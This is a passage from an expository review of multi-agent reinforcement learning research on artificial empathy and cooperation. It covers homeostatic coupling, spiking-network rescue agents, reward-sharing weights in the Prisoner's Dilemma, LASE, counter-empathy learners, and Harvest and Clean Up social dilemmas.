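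In the third task, both agents moved around a two-dimensional field and could collect, eat or pass food. An agent whose energy fell below −0.7 could not move until the other fed it. Each agent also had a 1 in 2,000 chance per step of an accident that immobilised it immediately. Without coupling, the agents didn't learn to help. In one episode with affective coupling, an agent fetched a food pellet and brought it to its immobile partner, which could then move again.

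### Why the uncoupled agents never shared

The failures in the first task follow from its design. Yoshida and Man show that an uncoupled agent holding the food always does best to eat it, because passing it risks letting the agent's own energy drop to Low. This remains true even if the agent can observe its partner's energy.

The finding that sharing requires coupling depends partly on how these agents earn reward. They are rewarded for reducing drive, and a well-fed holder has no drive left to reduce, so it loses almost nothing when its partner's death ends the episode for both. If the holder had instead received a reward of 1 for every step it was well fed, with the same discount factor of 0.99, it could have expected a discounted return of nearly 100 from a long life. It would then have had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive, and passing the food now and then would have been well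 worth the small risk.

The uncoupled holder in the corridor could have kept both agents alive with roughly a third of its time, which shows how little its partner's survival mattered to it. Carrying food across, returning and picking up more takes ten steps, and feeding itself takes two. One piece of food covers about 33 steps of an agent's energy use.

Either agent in the field might later need rescue, so both could benefit from exchanging favours, but they discounted future rewards too heavily for this to be a good test of reciprocity. An agent had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away is worth less than 1% of an immediate one.

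The experiments show that a vulnerable body isn't sufficient for helping, since every agent had one and only the coupled agents helped. They can't show that a body is necessary, because every coupled holder also had a need of its own. The formula suggests that it isn't necessary, because if D(holder) were always zero, the holder would still benefit from feeding its partner and would have less reason to keep the food.

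### Learning to read a partner's hunger

In those experiments, the simulator supplied the partner's true energy level. A real animal would have to infer it from the partner's face, voice or posture, and having a body itself might help it do so.

Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from its energy. Both agents had the same network, as members of a species might express hunger in the same way. The holder trained a second network, the decoder, to estimate the holder's own energy from its expression, checking each estimate against its actual energy. It then applied the decoder to its partner's expression and used the result to estimate its partner's drive.

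The researchers also tested untrained decoders with random weights. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals. In the cognitive and full conditions, the holder observed either its partner's raw expression or the decoder's estimate of the partner's energy.

| Condition | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
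| Cognitive, decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Affective | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Full, raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Full, decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the partners in the cognitive condition seem to have received almost no food. With coupling and a trained decoder, both agents lived six to eight times as long.

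Coupled holders with untrained decoders also kept their partners alive for much longer than uncoupled holders did. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and do not explain it, but they suspect continuous energy levels played a part, because it didn't happen in the food-sharing task.

One possible explanation is that a random decoder still responds to the partner's energy. Coupling gives the holder a reason to help as long as the decoder's output moves towards zero when the partner eats. Networks of this type often produce larger outputs for inputs further from zero, so a random decoder's output may move in the right direction even if its estimate of the partner's hunger is wrong. The output of some random decoders would move in the wrong direction, which would fit the wide confidence intervals. If this is correct, a holder can help without an accurate estimate of its partner's state.

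Yoshida and Man write that empathy can be learned. Their holder did learn to read its partner, but they set the weight of 0.5 themselves. The holder also relied on its partner having an identical body. If the partner's expression for "full" looked like the holder's for "starving", the holder would misread it, making the same kind of mistake as an agent that assumes everyone shares its dislike of bitter fruit.

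### Artificial pain and a rescue

Yi Zeng's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used a similar idea in a network modelled more closely on the brain (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022, *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*). It is a spiking neural network, whose artificial neurons communicate through brief pulses. The connection between two neurons grows stronger when one fires shortly before the other.

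Their agent first learned about pain from its own injuries, as follows:

1. It explored a grid, predicting where each movement would take it.
2. When it hit a dangerous object, its controls went wrong. A command to move right might send it left.
3. The mismatch between its predicted and actual positions activated its "pain" neurons.
4. Those neurons triggered others that turned the agent red, and it then saw its own colour.
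5. After 100 rounds of training, the sight of red was enough to activate the neurons for turning red and, through them, the pain neurons.

The neurons linking the sight of red to the act of turning red work like mirror neurons. The network also developed "anti-mirror" neurons, which fire when the agent itself shows pain but not when it sees another agent in pain. The observer therefore feels the pain without turning red, and can tell that the pain isn't its own. The caregiver-trained robot of Watanabe and colleagues could not make this distinction.

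In the rescue task, the trained agent was in a safe area and a second agent was in a dangerous one. A switch on the safe side opened a way out. When the second agent hit a dangerous object and turned red, the trained agent's pain neurons fired. When the trained agent touched the switch by accident, the second agent escaped and recovered, and the trained agent's pain stopped. The relief served as a reward, and the trained agent learned to go straight to the switch.

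Nobody assigned a reward to the switch, so the result is more interesting than a scripted rescue. But the rescuer had no other task and no other way to end its pain. Feng and colleagues say that by helping the other agent, the rescuer indirectly helps itself.

The follow-up, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, gave the rescuer something else to do. It earned 10 for reaching its own goal and lost 1 per step, so a detour to help was costly. Its total reward was

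own task reward + relief of empathic pain

The researchers used inhibitory neurons to dampen the pain signal, and measured the agent's "empathy level" by how strongly its pain neurons still fired. At 95%, the agent helped in every episode once trained. At 70% it helped in five to nine episodes out of ten, and at 45% in three to six. At 20% or below it never helped in the main comparison, and lost only 5 points on the way to its goal. Agents with intermediate levels were more likely to help when the detour was short.

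The agent began to help when relief made up about 47% of the combined reward, or roughly 9 points for relief against 10 for its own goal. Zhao and colleagues amplified the relief so that helping would come first, following a principle they had chosen for the agent: "Never remaining indifferent to others in distress." The agent learned what red meant and how to help, but the researchers set how much another's pain counted.

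They also tested groups of three agents with ten snowdrifts to clear. Each cleared drift gave every agent a reward of 6 and took 4 from the agent that cleared it. Groups of spiking agents with full empathy cleared 8.5 drifts on average, compared with 6.7 for agents trained on shared rewards, 4.6 for Empathic DQN and 4.3 for an ordinary DQN. With their empathy level at zero, the spiking agents cleared only 0.3 drifts, far fewer than the ordinary DQN, which also lacked empathy. The systems must therefore differ in more than empathy, so the comparison can't show whether shared pain works better than shared reward.

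#### Faked distress

An agent that responds to red as a sign of distress will also respond when its partner turns red without being in distress. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a partner that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials, the empathic agent helped 124 times when the distress was real and 63 times when it was faked. It reached its own goal in only four of the trials.

As a defence, the researchers had the agent also check whether its partner's surroundings matched its own experience of danger. It then ignored every faked signal and reached its goal in all ten trials. The researchers acknowledge that this deception was easy to detect, but the result is still a good example of cognitive empathy making affective empathy more useful, since the agent needed to know whether its partner was really in danger before acting on the shared pain.

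### A controller small enough to inspect

It is hard to see inside a trained network and find out why it helps. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, therefore built a small controller by hand. It doesn't learn. It simulates possible actions, scores the internal state that it expects to be in afterwards, and picks the action with the best score. The state includes

distress = own energy shortfall + λ × partner's energy shortfall

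where λ is the strength of the coupling. This distress feeds into measures of valence (how good or bad the state is) and arousal, which affect the score.

In a one-step version of the food-sharing task, the holder started with an energy of 0.55 and its partner with 0.20. The holder ate the food when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it when λ was higher. At λ = 0.95, passing the food left the holder with 0.54 instead of 0.79 and the partner with 0.44 instead of 0.19.

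That is a high threshold, considering how much hungrier the partner was. One reason may be that Sanyal's distress rises in direct proportion to the shortfall, so the same amount of food relieves as much distress in a slightly hungry agent as in a starving one. In Yoshida and Man's corridor, the drive grows with the square of the shortfall, so the same food reduces it more in a hungrier agent. This difference can matter as much as the weight. For a partner at −0.5 and a holder at −0.1, passing a piece of food reduces the coupled drive by 0.045 even at a weight of 0.5, while eating it reduces the drive by only 0.01.

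Sanyal also tested the agents in a corridor with food at one end, the partner at the other and a hazard in between. Without coupling, the holder fetched the food, ate it and did nothing while its partner weakened. With coupling, it carried the food across and passed it to the partner at step 9. Coupling raised the partner's final energy from 0.02 to 0.27 and lowered the holder's from 0.745 to 0.605.

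To find out what caused the helping, Sanyal altered the controller in different ways. A sham change that left the coupling intact made no difference. Switching the coupling off ended the helping in both tasks, and so did feeding the coupling an incorrect value for the partner's energy. The holder therefore helped only when accurate information about its partner reached the part of the controller that regulated the holder's own state.

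Coupling didn't always lead to a rescue. When living and moving used little energy, the holder helped at every tested λ from 0.25 to 1. When they used a medium or high amount, it never helped, even at λ = 1. The holder had 18 steps and could plan only ten ahead, so strong coupling could not make up for a task that was too demanding. Even in the easy setting, the holder's own losses rose sharply at the strongest coupling.

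Sanyal makes modest claims for the work. The holder that observed its partner without coupling behaved exactly like one that couldn't observe it, because setting λ to zero removes the only way the partner could affect the score. As Sanyal acknowledges, this result doesn't show that observation is useless in richer systems. The tasks are also deterministic, so repeating each one 64 times checked the code but added no evidence.

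### Is coupling just reward sharing?

Coupling sounds quite different from telling an agent to maximise its partner's reward. In Yoshida and Man's system, however, they are mathematically the same. Putting the coupled drive into the reward formula gives

r = β [(D(holder) + w D(partner)) now − (D(holder) + w D(partner)) next]

Separating the two agents' terms gives

r = β [D(holder) now − D(holder) next] + w β [D(partner) now − D(partner) next]

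The first part is the holder's ordinary homeostatic reward, and the second is w times the reward its partner would receive from the same kind of body. With w = 0.5, the holder maximises its own reward plus half of its partner's.

An earlier version of the work, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), describes the coupling as a term "in the individual's reward function". So although the idea comes from theories about shared bodily states, the partner's welfare is part of the agent's own reward. The weight on this term has the same role as the weight that Bussmann or Senadeera gave to another agent's estimated reward.

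Sanyal rejects this interpretation for the hand-built controller. The partner's distress disturbs the holder's internal state before the holder plans, and the planner then scores only the holder's predicted state. Sanyal contrasts this with a score that includes a separate term for the partner's welfare, and points out that removing the coupling between the partner's distress and the holder's state ends the helping without changing the planner.

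This is a real difference in how the controller works, but it doesn't keep the partner's welfare out of the score. One component of the score is "body-budget error", which Sanyal defines as the coupled distress and gives a weight of −0.4. Written out, that component is

−0.4 × own shortfall − 0.4λ × partner's shortfall

When an agent's objective combines its own bodily need with its partner's, the second half is a term for the partner's welfare. Cutting the coupling between the two needs doesn't distinguish this design from one with an explicit welfare term, because an agent with an explicit term would also stop helping if someone set that term to zero.

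The distinction would matter more if the partner's hunger changed the holder's bodily variables. Suppose the holder's drive were the square of the sum of its own energy and half its partner's. With the holder at its set point of 0 and its partner at −0.5, the drive would be (0 − 0.25)² = 0.0625. The holder could bring this to zero by overeating until its own energy reached 0.25, while its partner went on starving. This would share bodily states more literally than Yoshida and Man's sum of separate drives, but it would be worse for the partner.

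### Helping or looking away

Overeating is one way for an agent to relieve shared distress without helping its partner. A simpler way is to stop perceiving the partner's distress. Some of Batson's participants had an easy way to do this, but none of the coupled agents did.

In the corridor example, the holder could earn more by turning its back on its partner than by feeding it, if the system treated an unseen partner as having no needs. Suppose the holder is at its set point and its partner is at −0.5. Delivering a piece of food would earn the holder 100 × 0.5 × (0.25 − 0.16) = 4.5, after a walk. Turning its back would reduce its share of the partner's drive to zero, earning it 100 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 12.5 immediately. It would lose the same amount by looking back, so it would do best to keep its back turned.

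Yoshida and Man's holder couldn't look away from its partner because the simulator supplied the partner's energy or expression at every step. It also couldn't learn to misread the expression, since the decoder's training rewarded only accurate readings of the holder's own state. These are useful safeguards, but a robot that can point its camera elsewhere would lack the first.

Sanyal's distinction between the objective and the internal state matters here because an agent has more reason to block the signal the more completely its design keeps the partner out of the objective. Suppose a controller could switch off its own coupling. If its objective included its partner's actual energy, it would leave the coupling on because it would predict that the partner would otherwise starve. If its objective included only its own predicted state, switching the coupling off would remove some distress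 with no drawback. In the corridor, the holder also ended with more energy when Sanyal cut the coupling.

Zhao and colleagues' agent has a similar weakness. It earns its empathic reward when its pain neurons stop firing, and either rescuing its partner or damping those neurons would stop them. The agent couldn't choose damping because the researchers controlled it. But they found that agents helped less when they could see less. With full empathy, groups cleared 8.5 snowdrifts when they could see the whole grid and 6.8 when each agent could see only a 3 × 3 area. An agent with a narrow view might reduce its distress by walking away from the others, although the experiment didn't test whether any agent learned to do so.

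A designer could reduce this risk by making the agent's drive depend on what it believes about its partner instead of what it currently perceives. An agent that remembered its partner was starving, and could predict that the partner would get hungrier, would gain nothing by turning away. The check that protected Zhao and colleagues' agent from faked distress is a step in this direction, because it took into account the partner's situation and not just its colour. The designer would also have to prevent the agent from changing its beliefs just to feel better.

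A small change to the food-sharing task could test this. The researchers could couple the holder to its partner's visible expression, add a third action that draws a curtain across the mesh, and see whether the holder still passes the food.

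## How much weight others receive, and what happens when it is not returned

An agent that holds the food and can't look away from its starving partner will still keep it if it gives too little weight to the partner's hunger. The weight needed to make it help depends on how much it gives up by helping, how much the partner benefits and how the partner behaves. The Prisoner's Dilemma is simple enough that we can calculate this weight exactly.

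### How much concern is enough?

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher framed the game at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker named it in 1950. The players move at the same time. The table shows their payoffs, with the agent's first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the agent maximises

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × partner's payoff

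If its partner is sure to cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − λ), so the agent prefers to cooperate when λ is above 0.4. If its partner is sure to defect, cooperating is worth 5λ and defecting is worth 1, so it prefers to cooperate when λ is above 0.2. For a partner that cooperates with probability p, the threshold is (1 + p)/5.

Cooperating with a defector requires less concern for the partner than cooperating with a cooperator does. When an agent cooperates with a cooperator, it loses 2 points and its partner gains 3. When it cooperates with a defector, it loses 1 and its partner gains 4. An agent with λ = 0.3 would therefore exploit a partner it expected to cooperate and cooperate with one it expected to defect. The same is true at λ = 1/3, which is equivalent to Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 added to a full weight on the agent's own drive.

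Concern of this kind might explain why people cooperate even when they play only once and a partner cannot later repay or punish them. Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in One-Shot Prisoner Dilemma*, gave 47 people a one-shot version of the game and an empathy questionnaire. Many cooperated, and cooperation was associated with perspective-taking and empathic concern. Spitefulness was associated with personal distress instead. The study is small, but its results fit Batson's distinction between concern and distress.

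Selfish players can reach the same threshold by contract. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider players who agree to keep a fraction s of their rewards and give away the rest. With two players, each then earns s × own reward + (1 − s) × partner's reward, which is the formula above with λ = 1 − s. With the payoffs in the table, cooperating becomes the better choice against any partner once each player keeps less than 60% of their own reward. Players sign because they expect to profit, so selfish players can behave exactly like agents that care about each other.

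In larger groups, each agent has to give up more of its reward. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to be selfish and then gradually increased the share of reward they exchanged. In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples that grow back only if some are left. The group's total reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward, and 540 when each kept 29%. At 29%, an apple eaten by another agent was worth about 40% as much to an agent as one it ate itself. In Clean Up, the agents had to reduce the share they kept to between 25% and 29%. One of them became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and relied on its share of the others' rewards.

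These limits partly reflect how hard it is to unlearn selfishness. Agents that hadn't first learned to compete with each other also came to cooperate when they kept slightly more, though more slowly.

### Predicting a partner and valuing its outcomes

An agent usually doesn't know in advance whether its partner will cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues (revised August 2026) tested whether better predictions could make up for a lack of concern.

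Their agents use active inference, a theory in which an agent chooses actions that should lead to outcomes it prefers and reduce its uncertainty. In this game, that amounts to the λ formula plus a bonus for moves that would reveal more about the partner. Choices are slightly random, so an agent that only just prefers to cooperate will still defect fairly often.

The simpler agents predict their partner's move from the payoffs and the history of play. The others also learn a model of the partner. They keep many hypotheses about how cooperative, reciprocal, predictable and empathic it is, and after each round they give more weight to the hypotheses that predicted its move. When the hypotheses disagree, these agents rely more on the prediction from payoffs and history.

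The table shows how often two agents with the same λ both cooperated, over 100 rounds and 20 runs.

| λ | With learned partner model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 53.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.7 | 99.1% | 99.7% |

The results with the learned model are close to those expected from the thresholds. At λ = 0.3, an agent prefers to defect if it expects its partner to cooperate more than half the time. If two agents each cooperated independently half the time, both would cooperate in 25% of rounds. Learning about the partner helped at λ = 0.3 and 0.4, but made almost no difference at higher weights.

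Two selfish agents (λ = 0) never cooperated together, with or without the learned model. Two agents with the same model and λ = 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds.

This is a clear demonstration, but the payoffs determined the result in advance. These agents planned only one round ahead, and defecting earns more in a single round whatever the partner does, so a selfish agent had no reason to cooperate, regardless of its forecast.

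Planning further ahead can give an agent a reason to cooperate. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, agents with λ = 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when they planned one round ahead and 95% when they planned two. A completely selfish agent that understood tit-for-tat should do much the same. Cooperating now and defecting next round would earn it 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice would earn 5 + 1 = 6. If it made a new two-round plan every round, it would keep putting off the defection. An agent that predicts its partner's moves can therefore cooperate without caring about the partner, if the partner responds to how the agent treats it.

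When partners responded only weakly to each other, planning ahead slightly reduced cooperation. At λ = 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 53% to 46% when one of the two agents planned three rounds ahead.

The game is also a poor test of ill will, because spiteful and indifferent agents can't be told apart by their moves alone. Albarracin and colleagues tried negative weights, which make an agent value its partner's losses. Two of these spiteful agents defected together in every round, and two indifferent agents did so in 99.9% of rounds.

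### The cost of unconditional concern

An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating with a λ = 0 partner that defected, earning almost nothing while the partner earned almost 5 points per round. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and cooperated anyway.

The agent was acting correctly by its own standards. With λ = 0.6, being exploited is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3, the same as mutual cooperation, while defecting in return would be worth only 1. With a higher λ, the agent would prefer being exploited to mutual cooperation, even though the pair would earn 5 points in total instead of 6. The loss matters more to anyone relying on the agent's own payoff, such as an owner who sent it to negotiate.

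Powers, Smyrnakis and Tembine (2017), in *Empathy in Bimatrix Games*, found that partial altruism can lead players to fairer and more efficient outcomes. They argue that pure altruism is logically inconsistent unless some selfishness balances it.

Albarracin and colleagues suggest that an agent could lower λ when its partner exploits it, but they haven't yet built this. Fixed weights are a common simplification. For example, *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes that an agent is equally altruistic towards everyone it meets. Two earlier systems adjust the weight for each partner.

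### LASE: gifts for helpful partners

At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Kong, Huang and colleagues, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, presented a learner called LASE. It gives part of its reward to other agents according to how much they seem to be helping it. At each step, it does the following for each partner:

1. It estimates its own future return, given what everyone just did.
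2. It converts its view of the scene into a guess at what the partner sees, and uses this to predict how likely the partner was to take each possible action.
3. It calculates the return it would have expected from those predictions, holding everyone else's actions fixed.
4. It compares the two returns to decide what share of its current reward to give the partner.

The formula for that share is

gift = (actual return − expected return) / [(N − 1) × (best return − worst return)]

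N is the number of agents, and the best and worst returns are those the partner's possible actions could have produced. If the result is negative, LASE gives nothing. It then learns from the reward it has left plus any gifts it receives.

In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula simplifies. A partner that defects gets nothing, and one that cooperates gets a share of LASE's reward equal to 1 minus the probability LASE had assigned to its cooperating. If LASE thought cooperation 30% likely, it gives away 70% of its reward. If it thought cooperation 90% likely, it gives away 10%, and a partner it was certain would cooperate would receive nothing. Kong and colleagues compare this to the special pleasure of being helped by someone we had thought unkind.

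The formula also does not account for the size of a favour. It divides by the gap between the best and worst the partner could have done, so a partner that saves the agent's life can receive the same share as one that moves slightly out of its way.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with milder payoffs, two LASE agents each learned to cooperate about 93% of the time, while ordinary selfish learners ended up defecting. The LASE agents may not have reached 100% because the gifts shrink as cooperation becomes more predictable.

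Kong and colleagues also tested LASE in four larger games. In Coin Game, an agent that takes a coin of the other agent's colour gains 1 point, and the other agent loses 2. In a stag hunt, agents can catch a hare alone or join others to catch a more valuable stag. The other two were versions of Clean Up and of the snowdrift game that Zhao and colleagues used. Kong and colleagues compared LASE with selfish learners, agents averse to inequality, agents rewarded for influencing others, agents that learn to reward others, and agents trained on the group's total reward.

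LASE came close to the maximum total reward in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. Agents trained on the total reward did better than LASE in every game except the stag hunt. There, they tended to delay hunting because a successful hunter left the game and missed its share of later catches. In a larger version of Clean Up with eight agents, LASE groups earned 56.5 in total, compared with 20.8 for inequality-averse agents and 0.1 for selfish ones. LASE's advantage over inequality-averse agents was much smaller in the larger snowdrift game, where it earned 232.6 and they earned 227.8.

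In one run of the four-agent Clean Up, a single LASE agent did all the cleaning and collected no apples, but the other agents' gifts partly compensated it. On a scale where 1 means perfect equality, LASE scored 0.80 in this game, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the total reward. Selfish agents scored 0.82, but they had hardly any apples to divide.

The researchers tested whether LASE could tell its partners apart by placing it with an agent that always cleaned, one that acted at random and one that only collected apples. LASE gave the most to the cleaner and the least to the collector. In a group with three selfish learners, its gifts led one of them to start cleaning. When an agent trained on the total reward took LASE's place, it did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

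LASE is well protected against exploitation, but its gifts look more like compensation for help than concern for the partner. The partner's reward counts toward LASE's objective only through the share that the partner gives back. A formula fixes the size of each gift, so LASE doesn't choose to be generous, as a learner with gifting among its actions might.

### The Adaptive Empathetic Learner: empathy that can turn negative

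Chen and Wang (2019), in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy*, allow the weight to fall below zero. They call this counter-empathy, an emotional response opposite to the other's, and associate it with envy and gloating. Their Adaptive Empathetic Learner sets the weight by comparing its recent rewards with its partner's, after scaling both to lie between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 − 2 × (root-mean-square difference between the two agents' recent rewards)

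The agent then maximises its own reward plus this weight times its partner's. Identical rewards give a weight of 1, and the largest possible difference gives −1. The idea comes from Hebbian learning, with similar rewards replacing simultaneous activity. Chen and Wang suggest that empathy grew in a similar way among animals that succeeded or failed as a group, such as early human hunters.

With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from above, scaled by dividing by 5, the learner values each repeated outcome as follows.

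| Repeated outcome | Weight | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |
| Agent exploits its partner | −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 |
| Partner exploits the agent | −1 | 0 − 1 = −1 |

The best response is therefore steady cooperation with a cooperator and steady defection against a defector. Two agents that keep defecting on each other still have full empathy, because the weight measures how similar their rewards are, not how well they treat each other.

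In simulations with these payoffs, two empathetic learners soon cooperated, while two ordinary Q-learners mostly defected. A Q-learner paired with an empathetic learner also learned to cooperate, but only after a long time. When a partner switched from always cooperating to always defecting, the empathetic learner started defecting too, but it adapted more slowly than when a defector started to cooperate.

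In a hunting game, two strong and two weak agents could hunt alone or in pairs. The reward was 6 for a strong pair, 4 for a mixed pair and 2 for a weak pair. Q-learners paired strong with strong and weak with weak, but the empathetic learners formed mixed pairs. The total reward was the same in both cases, but the mixed pairs made the group more equal.

Chen and Wang also used the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers to split 10 units and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Q-learning proposers kept nearly everything. Two empathetic learners settled on an equal split, and an empathetic proposer also gave half to a Q-learning responder. An empathetic responder got a better deal from a Q-learning proposer than a Q-learning responder did. Counter-empathy helps the responder by making a very unequal offer worse than nothing. If a 9–1 split kept recurring, the responder's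 weight on the proposer's payoff would be −0.6, and accepting would be worth 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.44.

The proposer has a reason to share only if the responder can refuse. An equal split is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to the proposer, but so is keeping all 10 units, because the responder's zero reward cancels out the negative weight. The method also requires agents to see each other's rewards, which Chen and Wang regard as a major obstacle to using it in practice.

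### A partner that can give nothing back

Making an agent's concern depend on how its partner behaves protects the agent from exploitation, but it can also exclude those who most need help. For example, a well-fed agent holding food might not help a starving partner behind a mesh, because the partner can never affect it.

A fixed λ still applies in full when the partner cannot affect the holder's return. LASE gives the partner nothing in this case, because its weight depends on that influence. In the Adaptive Empathetic Learner, the gap between their rewards pushes the weight towards −1, so the holder benefits from the partner's hunger. A reward-sharing contract would probably leave the partner out too, because each player signs to gain from the others.

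Concern can depend on who is better off instead of who has been helpful. Some of Mohamed and colleagues' agents are averse to inequality in this way. With two agents, such an agent maximises

- own reward − β × (own − partner's), when it is ahead
- own reward − α × (partner's − own), when it is behind

When the agent is ahead, this is the same as giving weight β to its partner and 1 − β to itself. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 is greater than 5 − 5β, so β must be above 0.4, as λ had to be. But it always prefers to defect on a defector, since cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1. It can therefore resist exploitation without judging its partner's character, and it still gives weight β to a starving partner that can do nothing for it.

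This also has drawbacks. The weight turns negative as soon as the partner is ahead, and a partner could exploit the agent by wasting what it receives and staying poor.

In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, because that agent had to clean the river or pull the lever. The researchers therefore gave each agent a record of every agent's estimated returns over many episodes, and discounted an agent's gains if it had been ahead. In Escape Room, the job of pulling the lever then moved from agent to agent instead of always falling to the same ones.

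A designer could also combine a small fixed weight for everyone with a larger one for partners that reciprocate. With a fixed λ of 0.15, an agent would still defect against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the threshold is 0.2. But it would give up 1 point whenever someone else gained at least 5.7 as a result, so a well-fed agent would pass its food to a starving partner if the meal was worth six times as much to the partner. Others could still exploit such an agent, but only for favours where they gained much more than it lost.

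## Cooperation among self-interested learners, and selection for social motives

Most of the agents described so far help others because someone designed them to give some weight to another agent's reward, options or bodily needs. Other researchers leave out that weight, train several selfish learners at the same time in a shared environment, and see whether they learn to cooperate.

### Selfish learners and shared apples

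*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* studied self-interested learners in two games. In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay, and each can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and when one catches it, the other also earns a reward if it is close enough.

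Each player was a deep Q-network trained to maximize its own reward. In Gathering, the players fired at each other often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, they hunted together more when joint captures earned a larger reward. Self-interested learning could therefore produce either fighting or teamwork, depending on which was more rewarding.

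Most later studies use two games for larger groups, Clean Up and Commons Harvest (or Harvest). In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) sets the chance of regrowth per step at 5% with at least three apples close by, 0.5% with one and zero with none. If agents take every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the next episode. In Clean Up, waste keeps collecting in a river, and every episode begins with too much waste for any apples to grow. Agents earn no reward for cleaning the river.

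Harvest comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. When twelve selfish agents shared a larger map, they went through three phases:

1. For about 900 episodes they were poor at finding apples, so plenty of apples remained to grow back.
2. Then they became good at it and stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per episode as they had when moving at random.
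3. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its starting level.

The agents had learned to shoot each other, although the harvest alone would suggest that they had learned restraint. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were eating at any one time and the apples could grow back. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents' harvesting was much less sustainable. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise describes the result as sustainability through the exclusion of competitors. The group's total reward, which is the usual measure of cooperation in this field, rose here because of conflict.

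### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues added a modest social motive, the aversion to inequality described earlier. They took it from a model of human behaviour by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, and extended it to games in which rewards arrive at different times. Agent i, in a group of N, learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward at this step, and the sums run over the other agents, j. Each e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, with older rewards counting for less. Without this running total, an agent would seem deprived whenever a neighbour ate a moment before it did. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and the β term penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt.

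The best settings were α = 5 and β = 0.05. Even a guilt weight as small as 0.05 matters, because it penalizes the agent at every step until the running total fades. Suppose the total fades by 2.5% per step and the agent is already ahead of everyone. One more apple then reduces its reward by 0.05 at the first step and slightly less at each later one, or about 2 altogether, while eating the apple adds only 1.

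In Clean Up, groups of five guilty agents collected far more apples than selfish learners did, and two of the five regularly cleaned the river. A guilty agent can ease its guilt by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help there, because fining an agent for eating does little to make it clean the river.

In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. It fined agents that were eating more than it was, and they learned to take less. Each fine reduced its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50, and the fines used up much of what the group gained.

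Timing seems to explain much of this benefit. Overharvesting brings immediate rewards but does its damage much later, so agents have difficulty learning from the damage. The envy and guilt penalties apply while the overharvesting is happening, so they act as an early warning. When the researchers delayed these penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Of the two motives, only guilt ever gives positive weight to other agents' rewards. An envious agent gains when a richer one loses, so in Harvest a kind of ill will protected the apples for everyone. But guilt worked only when most of the group had it, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that selfish agents can easily exploit guilty ones.

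### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried a motive that doesn't mention other agents' rewards at all. Their agents earn a weighted sum of the ordinary reward and an influence reward. To calculate the second part, an agent considers what it might have done instead and how its partner would then have acted:

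c = Σ p(a′ | a) log [p(a′ | a) / p(a′)]

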